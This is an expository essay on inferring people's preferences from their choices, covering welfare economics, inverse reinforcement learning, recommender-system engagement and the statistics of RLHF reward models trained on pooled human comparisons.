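In 2009 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare from choices without trying to identify a true preference behind them. Their rule ranks option x above option y if, in every frame, the person never chooses y when x is also available. A frame is any feature of the situation that affects what she chooses but should not affect how good the options are for her.

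Suppose a canteen can put either cake or fruit at the front of the counter, and a customer chooses as follows:

| On offer | She takes, with cake at the front | She takes, with fruit at the front |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, fresh apple | Cake | Fresh apple |
| Cake, bruised apple | Cake | Bruised apple |
| Fresh apple, bruised apple | Fresh apple | Fresh apple |
| Cake, fresh apple, bruised apple | Cake | Fresh apple |

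She never takes the bruised apple when she could have the fresh one, so the rule ranks the fresh apple higher. But it cannot rank the cake against either apple, because she takes the cake in one frame and an apple in the other. This is a gap in the ranking rather than indifference, because if the cake and the bruised apple ranked equally, the fresh apple would rank above the cake, and it does not.

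The rule never produces a cycle if it is based on her choices from every set of options. Suppose it ranked cake above an apple, the apple above a pear, and the pear above cake. If the canteen offered all three, she could not take the apple because cake was available, the pear because the apple was available, or the cake because the pear was available. But she has to take something, so the rule cannot produce this ranking.

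The rule achieves this consistency by leaving some options unranked, so it gives no guidance where advice would be most useful. The more a frame affects people's choices, the fewer options the rule can rank. It supports replacing the canteen's bruised apples, for example, but can't settle whether cake or fruit should go at the front.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow economists to discard some choices. They give the example of American visitors to London who step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. These visitors do not want to be run over, and there is good evidence besides their choices that they have misunderstood their situation. Discarding such mistakes seems right, but in the canteen the ranking depends on which frame we treat as misleading, and the customer knows what is on the counter in both. The rule ranks the fresh apple first,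 the bruised apple second and the cake last if we discard the choices made with cake at the front, but it ranks the cake first if we discard the others.

### The search for an error-free chooser

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that much of behavioural welfare economics assumes an answer to this kind of question. In the method they called preference purification, the economist starts with inconsistent choices, removes the effects of psychological error, and takes what remains to be the person's real preferences. They objected that this treats a human being as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychologists have found no such agent.

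They imagined a canteen customer with unlimited attention, perfect self-control and no errors of reasoning. He may still feel more like cake when the cake is at the front. Seeing it first makes him want it, and that desire need not involve a false belief or an invalid inference. Removing a customer's errors would therefore leave his choices as dependent on the frame as before. This argument extends Sugden's earlier doubts about whether people have a true preference between an apple and a Mars bar that hunger does not affect.

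Daniel Hausman replied the same year that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. They need only judge that some choices are poor evidence of what is good for the person. Sam's case supports him, because we can tell that eating the wasabi was a mistake from what Sam believed and what was in the jar, without imagining a perfectly rational Sam. An idealised preference can also be defined as what someone would choose under certain conditions, whether or not anything in her mind now corresponds to it.

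These replies work well for false beliefs but do not settle the case of the cake. If an ideally rational customer would choose cake in one frame and fruit in the other, the definition gives two idealised preferences and no way to decide between them. An economist may be right to say that fruit is better for him because it is healthier, but she is then relying on a view about what is good for people rather than his preferences.

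Sugden proposes that economists value people's opportunities to get whatever they might want, without judging which of their wants are the real ones. A canteen that sells both cake and fruit offers the same opportunities whichever is at the front, so on this standard the arrangement does not matter. This avoids paternalism, but the manager still has to put something at the front, and that choice will affect what many customers eat.

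## Inferring goals from behaviour in machine learning, since 1998

Engineers began to infer preferences from behaviour because they needed goals for machines. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Someone has to supply the reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A reward function is easy to write for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), but nobody knows how to write one for driving considerately. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, proposed watching someone act and looking for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. He also hoped to use the method to model people and animals, as Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

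The problem became known as inverse reinforcement learning, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave three ways to solve it. The largest published application is probably in Google Maps. According to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its engineers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors like traffic, distance and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

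### Too many rewards fit

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero for every action in every situation explains all possible behaviour, because no action is better than any other and whatever a person does is optimal. Ng and Russell dealt with this by looking for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This rules out zero everywhere, but it doesn't show that the person was pursuing the reward found this way.

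More sensible rewards cause trouble too. Suppose a woman drives to work and cares only about time. The motorway takes 10 minutes to a bridge and another 20 from there to work, while the back road takes 40. If each minute counts as −1, the motorway scores −30 and the back road −40, so she takes the motorway.

Now suppose a researcher credits her with a different reward, +10 for taking the motorway as far as the bridge and −40 for the rest of the trip. The total is still −30, so this reward predicts the same choice. In general, we can pick any function h that assigns a number to each situation and replace the reward r with

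r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the situation that follows, E an average over what might follow, and γ the weight on the next period relative to this one. Whatever h adds on arrival in a situation, it takes away on departure. The total changes only by an amount fixed at the start, which is the same for every course of action. Researchers call this potential shaping.

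The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose the bridge closes and drivers who reach it must take a 45-minute detour. The motorway now takes 55 minutes, so she will switch to the back road. But under the researcher's reward the motorway scores 10 − 45 = −35, which still beats −40, so he wrongly predicts that she will keep taking it.

Two different rewards can explain the same driving, and someone who only wants to copy the driver while the roads stay the same can use either. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) aims to produce a program that performs a task well, and acknowledges that it cannot guarantee finding the expert's true reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes economics as a culture of inference and reinforcement learning as one of control. An economist who wants to know what the driver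 would gain from a new bridge needs the right reward, and so does an engineer whose robot will work somewhere new.

### Better actions, exponentially more often

Real people don't take the best action every time. Since about 2007, researchers have usually assumed that people choose better actions exponentially more often:

P(a in s) = exp(μQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(μQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. This is Luce's rule with one change. Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the expected value of what follows, so the formula covers people who plan ahead. Researchers call such a person noisily rational or Boltzmann-rational. If μ is 0.1 per minute, the driver takes the motorway on 73% of mornings while the bridge is open.

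In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues derived a version of the rule from a principle of caution. They looked for behaviour that matched the demonstrators' averages on certain features, such as the distance driven on each kind of road, and was otherwise as random as possible. The method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took on trips held back for testing.

Economists had reached the same formula two decades earlier. In 1987 John Rust studied when a bus company's maintenance manager replaced engines, which meant weighing the cost of a replacement now against the risk of a breakdown later. Rust extended McFadden's logit model to such sequences of choices, an approach now called dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that dynamic discrete choice is equivalent to the maximum-entropy approach that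 grew out of Ziebart's work. With the noise suitably scaled, the same reward leads to the same behaviour in both models, so they cannot be distinguished by observing behaviour.

Rust's model and the maximum-entropy model explain the noise differently. In Rust's model, as in McFadden's, the driver takes the back road on 27% of mornings for reasons that the researcher cannot see. In the maximum-entropy model, she values randomness for its own sake, though Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why anyone would. Other researchers treat the noise as error. A navigation app that sent her down the motorway every day would help her if the back road was a mistake, but harm her if she had a good reason for taking it.

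The formula is also hard to refute. Suppose μ is 1 and the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that she takes it. Every situation then has a value of log(1) = 0, because the probabilities add up to one, so future values have no effect and the formula returns exactly the probabilities we started with. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that some reward will therefore fit any behaviour in which every action has some chance of being taken. Unlike GARP, which a shopper can fail, this test can be failed only if the researcher first restricts what the reward may be.

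Researchers still rely on the assumption that people are noisily rational. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, use it to combine demonstrations with comparisons, and allow a different value of μ for each kind of feedback. Their method beat the alternatives they tested when feedback was scarce. But they generated the comparisons by computer from the same logistic formula, and took the demonstrations from a program trained on the true reward. Their experiments therefore show how well the method works if people are noisily rational, but do not test that assumption.

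### A maximiser and a minimiser who act alike

A researcher who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that a daily smoker values cigarettes highly, even if she gives in to temptation almost every time she buys them. Could he avoid this conclusion by estimating her errors as well as her reward?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot infer an irrational person's preferences from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which represents everything, including biases, that turns R into the person's behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

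For example, one observer thinks that the driver's reward is r, the negative of her travel time, and that she maximises it perfectly. Another thinks that her reward is −r, so she prefers longer journeys, but that she always picks the option with the lowest reward.

| | Motorway | Back road | She takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge open, maximiser of r | −30 | −40 | Motorway |
| Bridge open, minimiser of −r | 30 | 40 | Motorway |
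| Bridge closed, maximiser of r | −55 | −40 | Back road |
| Bridge closed, minimiser of −r | 55 | 40 | Back road |

Closing the bridge exposed the researcher's mistaken reward earlier, but it does not help here. Whatever maximises r also minimises −r, so the two observers will agree about what she does on any road network. Adding noise does not help either, because the logistic formula depends only on the product of μ and the reward, which stays the same when both change sign. Anyone who uses the formula has assumed that μ is positive.

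The observers would disagree about how to help her. A chauffeur who believed the second one would take her to work by the slowest route. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that a helper cannot avoid this kind of risk without further assumptions. Whatever the helper does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

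Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the perverse driver. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Changing two signs adds almost nothing to a program, so the perverse driver is about as simple as the sensible one. Other absurd explanations are even simpler. One is that the driver wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that her only goal is to do exactly what she does at each moment. Both need little more than a description of her behaviour.

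A believable account of a person needs more detail, because it has to specify each of her biases and its strength, such as how much an irrelevant number raises what she will pay for chocolate, and how much for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes the believable account more complex than the absurd ones. They do not prove this part, and all their claims about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, a notion nobody has fully defined. The argument about changing signs depends least on the choice of language, since almost any language can express a minus sign with very little code.

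Asking the driver which journey she prefers does not avoid the result, because her answer is also behaviour, and a perfectly perverse person would lie. We are sure that she isn't perverse, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that our confidence comes from assumptions we bring to the data. They call these normative assumptions, and think people share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

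Such shared assumptions run out sooner for the smoker, since reasonable people disagree about whether her purchases are mistakes.

Knowing how a person reached a decision might help us infer their goal. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what its variables stood for, we could see which calculation she used, but nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

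### Assumptions that narrow the answer

If people are noisily rational and know how the world responds to their actions, the main remaining obstacle to inferring their goals is potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a very general class of problems, that behaviour in one fixed environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in situations that never arise.

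If a person has three actions in each situation, the probabilities of those actions give us only two independent numbers, since the three must add up to one, but there are three rewards to find. Fixing the reward of one action in each situation, which economists call an anchor action, would supply the missing number. Peter Lee and colleagues used one in a 2026 study of people who read serial fiction online, by assuming that a reader who stops gets a reward of zero from then on. Rawat and Rust report that the study's model also accurately predicted how readers' behaviour changed in a field experiment. This supports using the model for forecasting, but stopping may not always have the same value to a reader, since she may go to bed or open a rival app instead.

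Observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments can also determine their reward up to a constant, as Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021. Simulations show that recovering a reward can be more useful than imitating behaviour. A program that had learned to imitate a four-legged walking robot failed completely when researchers disabled two of the robot's legs, but a program trained on a reward recovered by a suitable method learned to crawl. The proof behind that method assumes that the reward depends only on the situation and not on the action, which is rarely true of people's choices.

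Other work from 2025 and 2026 pursues a weaker goal or identifies further limits. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) seeks only a reward that would lead a player to respond to opponents in the same way, and shows that even this can be impossible to learn from one fixed pair of strategies. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns that when a model of travel omits something relevant, the learned reward can reflect people's beliefs and constraints as well as their preferences. For example, a commuter who never takes the train because she doesn't know about it will appear to dislike trains.

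These assumptions all concern the reward. To study errors, researchers can instead treat the reward as known and infer people's mistakes from their behaviour. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players in 2025. They assumed, very plausibly, that a server wants only to win the game, and used where players aimed their serves to infer what they believed about their chances. They concluded that mistaken beliefs led the players to serve suboptimally. There is no equally safe assumption about what a smoker wants. Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, so there has been little progress on Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

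### Clicks as revealed preference

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and products that people see online, collect far more data on behaviour than any experimenter could. A typical system predicts how likely a user is to click on, like or share each item, or how long she will watch it, and ranks the items by a weighted sum of these predictions. Its designers treat engagement as revealed preference. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system could show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products.

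*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two decision-makers. The reflective one, system 2, decides whether using a site is worth her time. The impulsive one, system 1, can keep her scrolling after system 2 would have stopped.

In a simplified case, each good post is worth 3p to a user's system 2. Once she has seen the good posts, every further post wastes 1p of her time. If there is a 90% chance after each post that impulse leads her to view another, she sees nine further posts on average.

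| Feed | Good posts | Chance that impulse carries her on | Average posts seen | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 50% | 5 | 11p |
| Better posts | 6 | 50% | 7 | 17p |
| More tempting | 4 | 90% | 13 | 3p |
| Still more tempting | 4 | 95% | 23 | −7p |

Compared with the original feed, better posts raise both engagement and benefit, while more tempting posts raise engagement much further but cut the benefit by almost three quarters. A company that judges feeds by how many posts people view would choose the most tempting one, unless users foresaw the loss and deleted the app. The company therefore cannot tell from total engagement alone whether it rose because the product improved or because it became harder to put down.

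The model's premise that only system 2's benefit counts is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Sugden might ask why a user's enjoyment of an idle half-hour should not count.

### The Twitter audit

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested how far engagement and stated preference diverge on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and used a browser extension to collect about ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each user and about ten of the latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Each user then saw the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

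| Share of political tweets | Chosen by the algorithm | Latest from accounts followed |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing anger | 62% | 52% |
| Hostile to the other political side | 46% | 38% |

Readers also said that the political tweets the algorithm chose made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred its choices overall, but not its political ones. It did worst on politics, where a tweet can draw a reaction from people who would rather not have seen it.

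The weights that Twitter published two months later suggest how this could happen. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like, and a furious reply counted the same as a friendly one, but the weights may have been different during the audit.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets they had collected by what each user said she wanted to see. The resulting feeds contained less anger, partisanship and hostility. But users tended to want tweets from their own political side more than the other side's, so ranking by their answers might reinforce echo chambers. Nobody used these feeds, and the participants had little at stake when they answered, so some may have claimed to want more edifying tweets than they would enjoy.

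The audit shows that clicks and answers lead to different feeds, but it cannot show which feed is better for people. In 2024 Arpit Agarwal and colleagues proposed using a third kind of evidence, whether users come back, to estimate what a site is worth to them. They assumed that impulse prolongs a visit but does not cause the next one. This identifying assumption is much like assuming an anchor action, and a user who opens an app out of habit would violate it.

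Feeds can also change their users' attitudes. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of about 1,250 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. Users who saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic measures, became about two points warmer towards that party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more became colder by a similar amount. These shifts are small, but a user's later clicks may therefore partly reflect what the system has already shown her.

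## Reward models trained on human comparisons, since 2017

Engineers can learn preferences from the records that drivers and social media users leave of their behaviour, or they can ask people for comparisons, as Thurstone did with handwriting. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips of a program playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. They trained a reward model to predict these choices by scoring the behaviour, then trained the program to behave in ways that scored highly. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to make InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model.

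### From a comparison to a score

Developers usually begin by training a language model to imitate answers written by people. Good answers take time to write, and it is often easier to say which of two answers is better, so developers next collect two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a rater to choose. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. The prompt is a question about who is president of South Africa. One model's answer is Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018. The rater picks another model's answer, which is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a reminder to check the latest sources.

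The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If the rater prefers y₁ to y₂, the loss for that comparison is

ln(1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer is ahead by 2, and 2.13 if it is behind by 2. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total loss, which is the same as finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.

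This is a binary logit, the two-option version of the model McFadden used for BART. A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. It turns the prompt and answer into a list of features (4,096 numbers in one mid-sized model) and adds them up with estimated weights, as McFadden did with travel time and fare. McFadden chose his features himself, but developers usually let training adjust both the features and the weights.

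The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, as in any model of this kind, and it can differ between prompts because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. If a poem written for one prompt scores 6 and a recipe written for another scores 2, we cannot conclude that raters liked the poem more. The formula also sets the scale parameter to 1, so noisier raters lead to smaller gaps between scores.

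Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Because reward models make mistakes, training on the score alone can produce answers that exploit those mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. They maximise

average score − τ × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and τ sets the size of the penalty. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of an answer would be proportional to

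π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)

where π₀ is its original probability. The arbitrary constants do no harm here, because each one multiplies the weight of every answer to its prompt by the same factor. But a small τ magnifies differences in score. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores 1 higher, its probability rises to 73% when τ is 1 and to more than 99% when τ is 0.2.

Direct preference optimisation uses this formula in reverse. If a language model gives answers the probabilities π, then π would be the perfect result of training on the score

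r(x, y) = τ ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + a constant for the prompt

When we put this score into the loss for a comparison, the constant cancels. The loss then depends only on the language model's probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the comparisons. They still assume that raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

Practice has since become more varied. Liu and colleagues cover training in which an AI model makes the comparisons, and training on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Some developers ask for comparisons based on written principles instead of a rater's overall preference. But as in the original method, most RLHF pipelines still train a single reward model on everyone's comparisons combined, according to Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*.

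### Pooling raters who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of utility, the other 40% prefer B by 4 units, and everyone chooses with the usual logistic noise.

| Share of raters | Preference | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | A by 2 | 88.1% |
| 40% | B by 4 | 1.8% |

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A by 2 units of utility and 40% prefer answer B by 4. Under a logistic choice model, A wins 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by ln(0.536/0.464), or 0.14. Yet B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.4. Strong preferences count for little more than moderate ones because the logistic curve flattens out. Doubling the strength of a preference from 2 to 4 raises the chance of picking the preferred answer only from 88% to 98%. Later training can turn the small gap in scores into a large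 gap in probabilities. With the KL penalty coefficient τ at 0.05, A's probability would rise from 50% to about 95%.

Saying that B is better on average assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both groups, which no choice data can establish. But even to someone who rejects such comparisons, the example shows that a reward model's score is not an average of the raters' utilities.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that trains a chatbot to advise American students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for the few who need them. They add that always letting the strongest preferences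 win could be dangerous, because it could favour people with extreme views. They also prove that scores learned from pooled comparisons still rank answers by average utility if the raters' departures from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each.

More comparisons of the same kind would not show which case we are in. A would also win 53.6% of the time if every rater preferred it by 0.14, and then A would have the higher average utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that win rates cannot reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility unless choice probabilities rise linearly with differences in utility. Less noise makes the problem worse, because raters who always pick the answer they prefer give no information about how much they prefer it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues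 describe a proof that the best possible average utility can exceed what a reward model achieves by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the scale parameter.

Asking each rater more than one question can help distinguish the two populations. If raters compared A and B twice, with independent noise each time, 86% of the divided population would give the same answer both times, compared with 50% of the population with a uniform slight preference. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of tastes under fairly mild assumptions. Economists similarly use repeated choices by the same people to estimate mixed logit models. Sun and colleagues propose recording how long raters take to answer, because response times carry information about the strength of a preference.

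Raters can differ in their instructions as well as their tastes. In one public dataset, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of comparisons and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used for training | Harmful answer scored above safe one | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
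|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

For the last row, the researchers trained a model to give each answer a range of possible scores, then used a score near the bottom of that range. The two sets of raters disagree about an answer that is helpful but harmful, so its range is wide and the score used is low. This method roughly halved the failures, even though the model was not told which instructions each rater had followed. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

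### A voting rule inside the loss

When raters disagree, fitting scores to their choices ranks the answers by average win rate. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this ranking is the Borda count, a voting rule. At the best-fitting scores, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would reduce the loss. The predicted average rises with the answer's score, so an answer that wins more often on average gets a higher score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a score for each answer that training can adjust freely.

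The Borda count can rank one answer below another even when most raters prefer the first. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and nobody makes mistakes. C is a slightly clumsier version of B.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
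| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters rank A first. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B. This is related to the red bus/blue bus problem. Luce's axiom implies that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on C, but when developers fit a model based on that axiom to comparisons from raters who disagree, including C can reverse the order of A and B.

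Near-copies are common because language models often produce several paraphrases of one answer. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues have proposed giving less weight to answers with many close neighbours. Developers would first have to decide how to measure closeness, much as a researcher using nested logit first has to group the options.

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers treat disagreement among raters as noise and replace the raters' answers to each comparison with the majority answer before fitting the scores. In the example, A would then win both its comparisons and get the highest score, so this apparent data cleaning would determine which answer the language model learns to give.

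Raters who understood the rule could also manipulate it. If the 60% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first. So the comparisons are not incentive compatible for raters who care what the model learns.

The Borda count can be defended, however, because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Critics reply that it rewards blandness. Either way, a developer who uses the standard loss adopts a view about whose preferences should prevail, perhaps without noticing.

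### Win rates that no scores can match

The Borda count describes the best-fitting scores, but even these may fit badly. In the earlier example, a third of people rank three options ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. Since the odds are two to one, matching these win rates would require r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) each to equal ln 2, for a total of 3 ln 2. But the three differences always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. The best-fitting reward model therefore gives all three options the same score and predicts that each option has an even chance of winning any comparison.

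The Bradley–Terry model also rules out many patterns that contain no cycle. It cannot fit win rates of 75% for A over B, B over C and A over C, because the first two imply a rate of 90% for A over C. A population of people with consistent but differing rankings could produce those figures, so they do not show that anybody is irrational.

The Bradley–Terry model is more restrictive than consumer theory. GARP prohibits certain cycles in a buyer's choices but places no condition on how strong her preferences are. Under Bradley–Terry, the strength of the preference for A over C, measured in log-odds, must equal the strength for A over B plus the strength for B over C. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but ten scores contain only nine free numbers because the model uses only the differences between scores. The 45 win rates must therefore satisfy 36 independent equations exactly. However, the model tolerates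 noise in individual choices, which Afriat's test does not.

Economists and engineers also tend to use their conditions differently. An economist who finds that a buyer violates GARP learns that no utility function explains her purchases. Training a reward model produces scores whether or not any scores can fit the comparisons, and the scores look the same either way. To detect a poor fit, a developer would have to compare predicted win rates with actual ones, which requires repeated comparisons of the same pairs of answers.

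Nash learning from human feedback is one alternative that does without scores. Developers train a language model so that its answers win at least half of all comparisons against those of any rival model. In the cycle above, the model would give each of the three answers a third of the time. In the election, it would give A every time, because A beats both others. But the method still depends on win rates, so it would also choose A when 60% of raters prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 4.

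### Richer features and more visible cycles

A reward model can give two answers different scores only if its features distinguish them. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures how far a model's loss exceeds the lowest loss that any set of predicted win rates could achieve, and divides this excess into two parts. The embedding loss arises when the features treat different answers as the same. The agreement cost arises when no scores can match the win rates that remain visible through the features. More detailed features reduce the embedding loss but tend to increase the agreement cost, because they reveal cycles that coarser features hid.

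Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated raters, people's ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi types, and judgments of chatbot conversations. They used standard text encoders to turn the jokes, sushi names and conversations into features, and varied the number of features. As that number grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Dong and colleagues also show that direct preference optimisation faces the same trade-off.

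The rise in the total needs another explanation, though. In the cycle of three answers, the best scores are all equal whether the features distinguish every answer or cannot distinguish A from C. Distinguishing A from C turns embedding loss into agreement cost and leaves the total unchanged. More generally, a model need not use additional features, so adding them cannot worsen the best achievable fit as long as training is perfect and the scores are unrestricted. Imperfect fitting or limits on the scores may have caused the rises in the experiments. The argument that better features cannot remove cycles is therefore stronger than the argument for using fewer features.

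### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one answer to another, a reward model should presumably give the preferred answer a higher score. The Borda count guarantees this when each answer's score can vary freely. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that the guarantee can fail when a model scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features, using the best-fitting weights, even if it has every rater's complete ranking.

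Their proof contains an incorrect value, which Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, say can be corrected. Adjusting the raters' tastes gives an example that works. Suppose answers differ in two features:

| Answer | Detail | Courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.05 |

Two thirds of raters value a unit of courtesy three times as much as a unit of detail. The others want as little detail as possible and do not care about courtesy. Everyone prefers D to C, because the first group gains more from the extra courtesy than it loses from the reduced detail, and the second group prefers less detail. The data also include one near-copy each of A and B, with 0.1 less detail than the original. Every rater compares every pair.

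The best-fitting weights are about 0.42 for detail and 0.09 for courtesy, so D scores about 0.04 less than C. Raters split two to one on the other 14 pairs, and those pairs largely determine the weights. Since the split is the same for A against B, B against C and A against C, the best-fitting scores for the three are roughly evenly spaced. The three already have evenly spaced detail values, so courtesy gets little weight. The unanimous comparison has little influence because C and D have almost the same features.

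Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical. Developers usually adjust a reward model's features during training, so a counterexample with fixed features does not show how often such a model's scores contradict a unanimous preference among raters. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible formulas, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and some simple neural networks. They think the problem matters most when a few written principles take the place of raters, since large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously. If the principles were helpfulness and harmlessness, for example, an answer could be both more helpful and less harmful than another and still get a lower score.

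One proposed repair, by Ge and colleagues, replaces the loss with a rule that respects every unanimous preference and otherwise favours the answers that beat the most other answers in majority votes. They assume that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce each rater's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy propose changing the data instead. If the differences in features between compared answers are all the same size and point equally often in every direction, the best linear model under the original loss respects unanimous preferences. Few real datasets are likely to be so balanced, and even with balanced data the model can contradict majority preferences that are consistent with one another.

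Nasipuri and colleagues add a separate correction to each answer's weighted sum, and look for the smallest corrections that make the scores respect every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. This works for any raters and any features, but only for answers that raters have already compared. A new answer has no correction, so the language model must learn from the weighted sum alone. They therefore propose a second version that also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong, which requires larger corrections. On one real dataset, the resulting model contradicted unanimous or majority preferences about 16% less often than a standard linear reward model did.

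## What the comparisons behind reward models measure, since 2022

However developers pool their raters' comparisons, the result depends on what each comparison measures. A rater reads a prompt and two answers, then clicks on one of the answers. Researchers disagree about which kind of preference the click expresses. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the economists' theory of revealed preference. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned InstructGPT to the "stated preferences" of a specific group of people, mostly their own raters and researchers.

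### The rater's task

A rater who compares two answers chooses only which button to press, and she doesn't receive the answer she picks. Somebody else usually wrote the prompt, and she earns the same whichever answer she chooses. A person who bids for a mug, by contrast, may have to pay for it and take it home. The rater's click therefore reveals a preference between the answers only if we assume that she presses the button for the one she would rather have.

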